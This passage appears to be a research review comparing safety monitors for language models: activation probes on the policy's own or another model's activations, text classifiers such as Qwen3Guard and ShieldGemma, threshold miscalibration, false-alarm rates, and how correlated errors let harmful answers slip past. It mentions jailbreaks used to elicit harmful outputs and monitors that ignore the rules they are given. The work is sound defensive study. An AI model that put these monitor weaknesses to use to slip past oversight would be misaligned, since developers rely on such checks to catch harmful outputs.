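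The simple confidence score also comes from the original run. It compares the probabilities the model gave the hinted answer and the alternative, on the theory that a model that barely preferred the hinted answer probably needed the hint. On the posts, it did nearly as well as the trained monitors. On the code task, its AUROC was only 0.56 in Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.94 for the native monitor, but in Gemma-4-12B it was 0.82, compared with 0.80.

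The original run helped more on borderline cases, the 13–17% of test posts where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made the difference. Every method did worse on these posts, and the AUROC of the confidence score was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. Native monitors had the highest average on them in all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full test. This makes sense if borderline outcomes depend on details of the particular run that a replay in a slightly different context may not reproduce.

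Native access also helped with forecasting. In Qwen3-14B, Oldfield and colleagues had monitors predict, from only the run without the hint, whether adding the hint would change the answer. Monitors of the original run again did best, so they were not relying only on traces of the model giving way to the hint.

All of these replays used the policy's own weights. A monitor attached to Qwen3-14B could draw on the way Qwen3-14B processes almost the same text, including signs of what it would have answered without the hint. A monitor attached to a Llama model could draw only on the way Llama processes that text, which may be a much worse guide to Qwen. The 0.014 drop therefore comes from losing the original run, and changing to a different model could cause a much larger drop.

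### When the reader is a different model

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared different models, but studied correctness rather than harm. The researchers gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations on the question, and others used another model's. Over the full test sets, the probes that used the model's own activations had little or no advantage.

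One reason is that the models tended to succeed on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected Gemma's success could also predict Llama's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models got right. Among these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still gave none on mathematical ones.

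The 5% is good evidence that activations contain something specific to each model's memory, but it exaggerates the benefit in ordinary use. If Llama answered correctly and Gemma didn't, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma would fail wrongly suggests that Llama would fail too. Selecting only such questions makes the other model's activations look less useful than they would on a normal mix of questions.

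Studies of hallucination suggest that the size of the model reading a text matters more than whether that model also wrote it. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained detectors on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B, each using its own model's answers to trivia questions, and then tested them on the other models' answers. For most models' answers, the detector built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, worked best. Each detector generally scored highest on its own model's answers, but it had also trained on answers of that kind, so the higher scores may not be due to its model having written the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports similar results for five models and suggests that its probes mostly detect features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text.

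Changing the subject of the questions hurt detection more. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63, even though the same Gemma model generated and processed the answers.

Results are mixed when models use words instead of activations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour under altered conditions. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer was a better guide to its behaviour than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

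Most of these studies try to detect something about the policy, such as whether it knows a fact or gave in to a hint. Whether an answer contains instructions for a bomb depends on the text, which any competent reader can try to judge, so the policy's own activations should matter less there. The tests by Mishra and colleagues are consistent with this, since a classifier that used a small embedding model caught about as many harmful requests as a linear probe on the policy's activations.

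The fullest comparison for harmful answers is by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?* They used jailbreaks to get both harmful and harmless answers from Qwen2.5-32B, and tested native probes against two text monitors: a Qwen2.5-7B model they fine-tuned for the job, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with four billion parameters. They then used the same probes as replay probes by running answers from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B. The text monitors read those answers directly. The table gives the AUROC for the two text monitors and two of the four probes. The mean probe averages activations over the whole exchange, and the rolling probe averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time and keeps the highest average.

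| Monitor | Answers from Qwen2.5-32B (native) | Answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B (replayed) | Answers from Qwen3-4B (replayed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The text monitors did best in every column, even on Qwen3-4B, where they were given only the prompt and the answer while the replay also included the model's hidden reasoning. They did worse on the smaller models' answers than on those from the 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the probes' losses must come from harder test material. The mean probe lost far more than that would explain, but the rolling probe held up well on the smallest model.

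Guan and colleagues fitted no native probes in the smaller models, so their results can't show how much a replay loses compared with native activations on the same answers. The policies and the model that read the replays were also all Qwen models. A test across model families would need, for example, native probes in a Llama policy and replay probes in both Qwen and Gemma, all scored on the same harmful answers.

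Native probes need little extra computation because the policy has already computed the activations they read. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many extra operations as the rolling probe. A replay probe loses this advantage because a second model has to process the text.

Even so, a replay probe can be useful. Guan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The fine-tuning raised the average success rate of two jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50%. Blocking every answer that the rolling probe in Qwen2.5-32B flagged cut the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. But nobody tried to write jailbreaks that would also get past the probe.

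### Thresholds and false alarms

A developer has to choose a threshold score above which each of these monitors raises an alarm. A threshold that works on one collection of text often fails on another. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful questions in XSTest. On toxic prompts from OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19–34%, depending on the model.

If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread on both benchmarks, a fall from 90% to 22%, as seen in two of the four models, means that harmful prompts scored about two standard deviations lower on OR-Bench. If harmless prompts had dropped by the same amount, AUROC would have stayed the same and not revealed the shift. But AUROC fell too, from about 0.9 to between 0.67 and 0.84.

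At their default threshold, the probes caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A test whose only harmless examples were ordinary instructions would have missed these false alarms.

Ready-made text monitors also need new thresholds. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested several on cases about regulations such as data protection law. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its built-in threshold gave an F1 score of only 0.16 out of 1. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.80, and the same method raised WildGuard's F1 from 0.12 to 0.72. Their own probe can take its direction from one set of domains and be tested on another, but with a fixed threshold from elsewhere it wrongly flagged 77–94%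 of acceptable cases.

A better threshold can't fix a monitor that ignores the rule it should apply. Sadhu and colleagues describe a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A safety classifier correctly flagged the case, but it still did so when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. Some classifiers have a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule. But one that did receive it, and cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem. Developers therefore can't assume that a fast monitor will follow a new policy just because they put it in the prompt.

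Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. Guan and colleagues set thresholds using 51 harmless answers, so a 1% false-alarm target corresponded to about half an answer. With a 5% target, the mean probe flagged 19% of harmless test answers, compared with 5.6% for Qwen3Guard.

ShieldGemma's results show that AUROC is a poor measure of detection at a strict threshold. Llorente-Saguer compared ShieldGemma with four other kinds of monitor on the same requests.

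| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probes, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC varies by only 0.06 in this table, while the share of harmful requests that get through varies from less than 1% to 70%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A monitor with that rate would flag 999 harmless requests. ShieldGemma would catch about 30 harmful ones, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. WildGuard would catch nearly all 100, but still only 9% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could hardly block every flagged request, but could send them to a slower, more accurate check.

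### What developers use

Developers have worked on both text monitors and activation monitors. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are text monitors with public weights. For activation monitors, Oldfield and colleagues cite an Anthropic paper on "production-grade" defences against jailbreaks and Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 5, which they list as an example of detecting prompt injections. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic post on reusing a model's representations to reduce the compute that safety classifiers need, which is the same saving Guan and colleagues measured.

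Live traffic is a harder test than a benchmark. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues in which activation probes failed when production data differed from their training data. None of the comparisons described here used a developer's live traffic, so their detection rates are probably higher than a deployed monitor would achieve, and their thresholds would need to be reset.

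### Failing on the same cases

A monitor is useful only if it catches cases that the policy gets wrong. Suppose that the policy responds harmfully to 10% of a set of dangerous requests, and that the monitor would miss the harm in 10% of them. If p and q are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, then

P(both fail) = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With both rates at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

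| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the policy's failures that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The monitor has the same overall accuracy in every row. But with a correlation of 0.5, it misses more than half of the policy's harmful responses, and 5.5 times as many reach users as with an independent monitor.

A less accurate monitor can catch more of a policy's failures than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the policy's. If the policy fails on 10% of cases, a monitor that misses 20% of cases independently of the policy leaves uncaught failures in 2% of all cases, while a monitor that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the policy's failures, leaves them in 3.8%.

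A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for models from different families, at least on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. The correlation between their errors would be 0.6 if each model was right half the time, and about 0.38 if each was right 80% of the time. (This correlation equals CAPA when there are two possible labels and the models have equal error rates.) None of these studies measured the correlation between a policy's harmful answers and a monitor's misses.

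Similarity between the two models helps mainly when someone wants to transfer a probe from one to the other, because maps between related models tend to fit better. But related models are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which may leave the transferred probe with nothing to detect.

Text monitors and replay probes don't need a map, so their developers can choose a model from an unrelated family without that drawback. They would still want a capable model, given how much size mattered for detecting hallucinations. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models seem to share more of their errors, even when different companies train them, so using a monitor from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence.

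It is less clear how independent native probes are from the policy. They use the policy's weights but can disagree with its behaviour, since a model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The probe's errors would then be less correlated with the policy's than the shared weights suggest. But in Mishra and colleagues' tests on reworded requests, the detectors that clearly outperformed the policy's own refusals also tended to follow its decisions, including its mistakes.

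A developer can measure the overlap directly by collecting harmful answers that the policy has actually given and counting how many the monitor misses.
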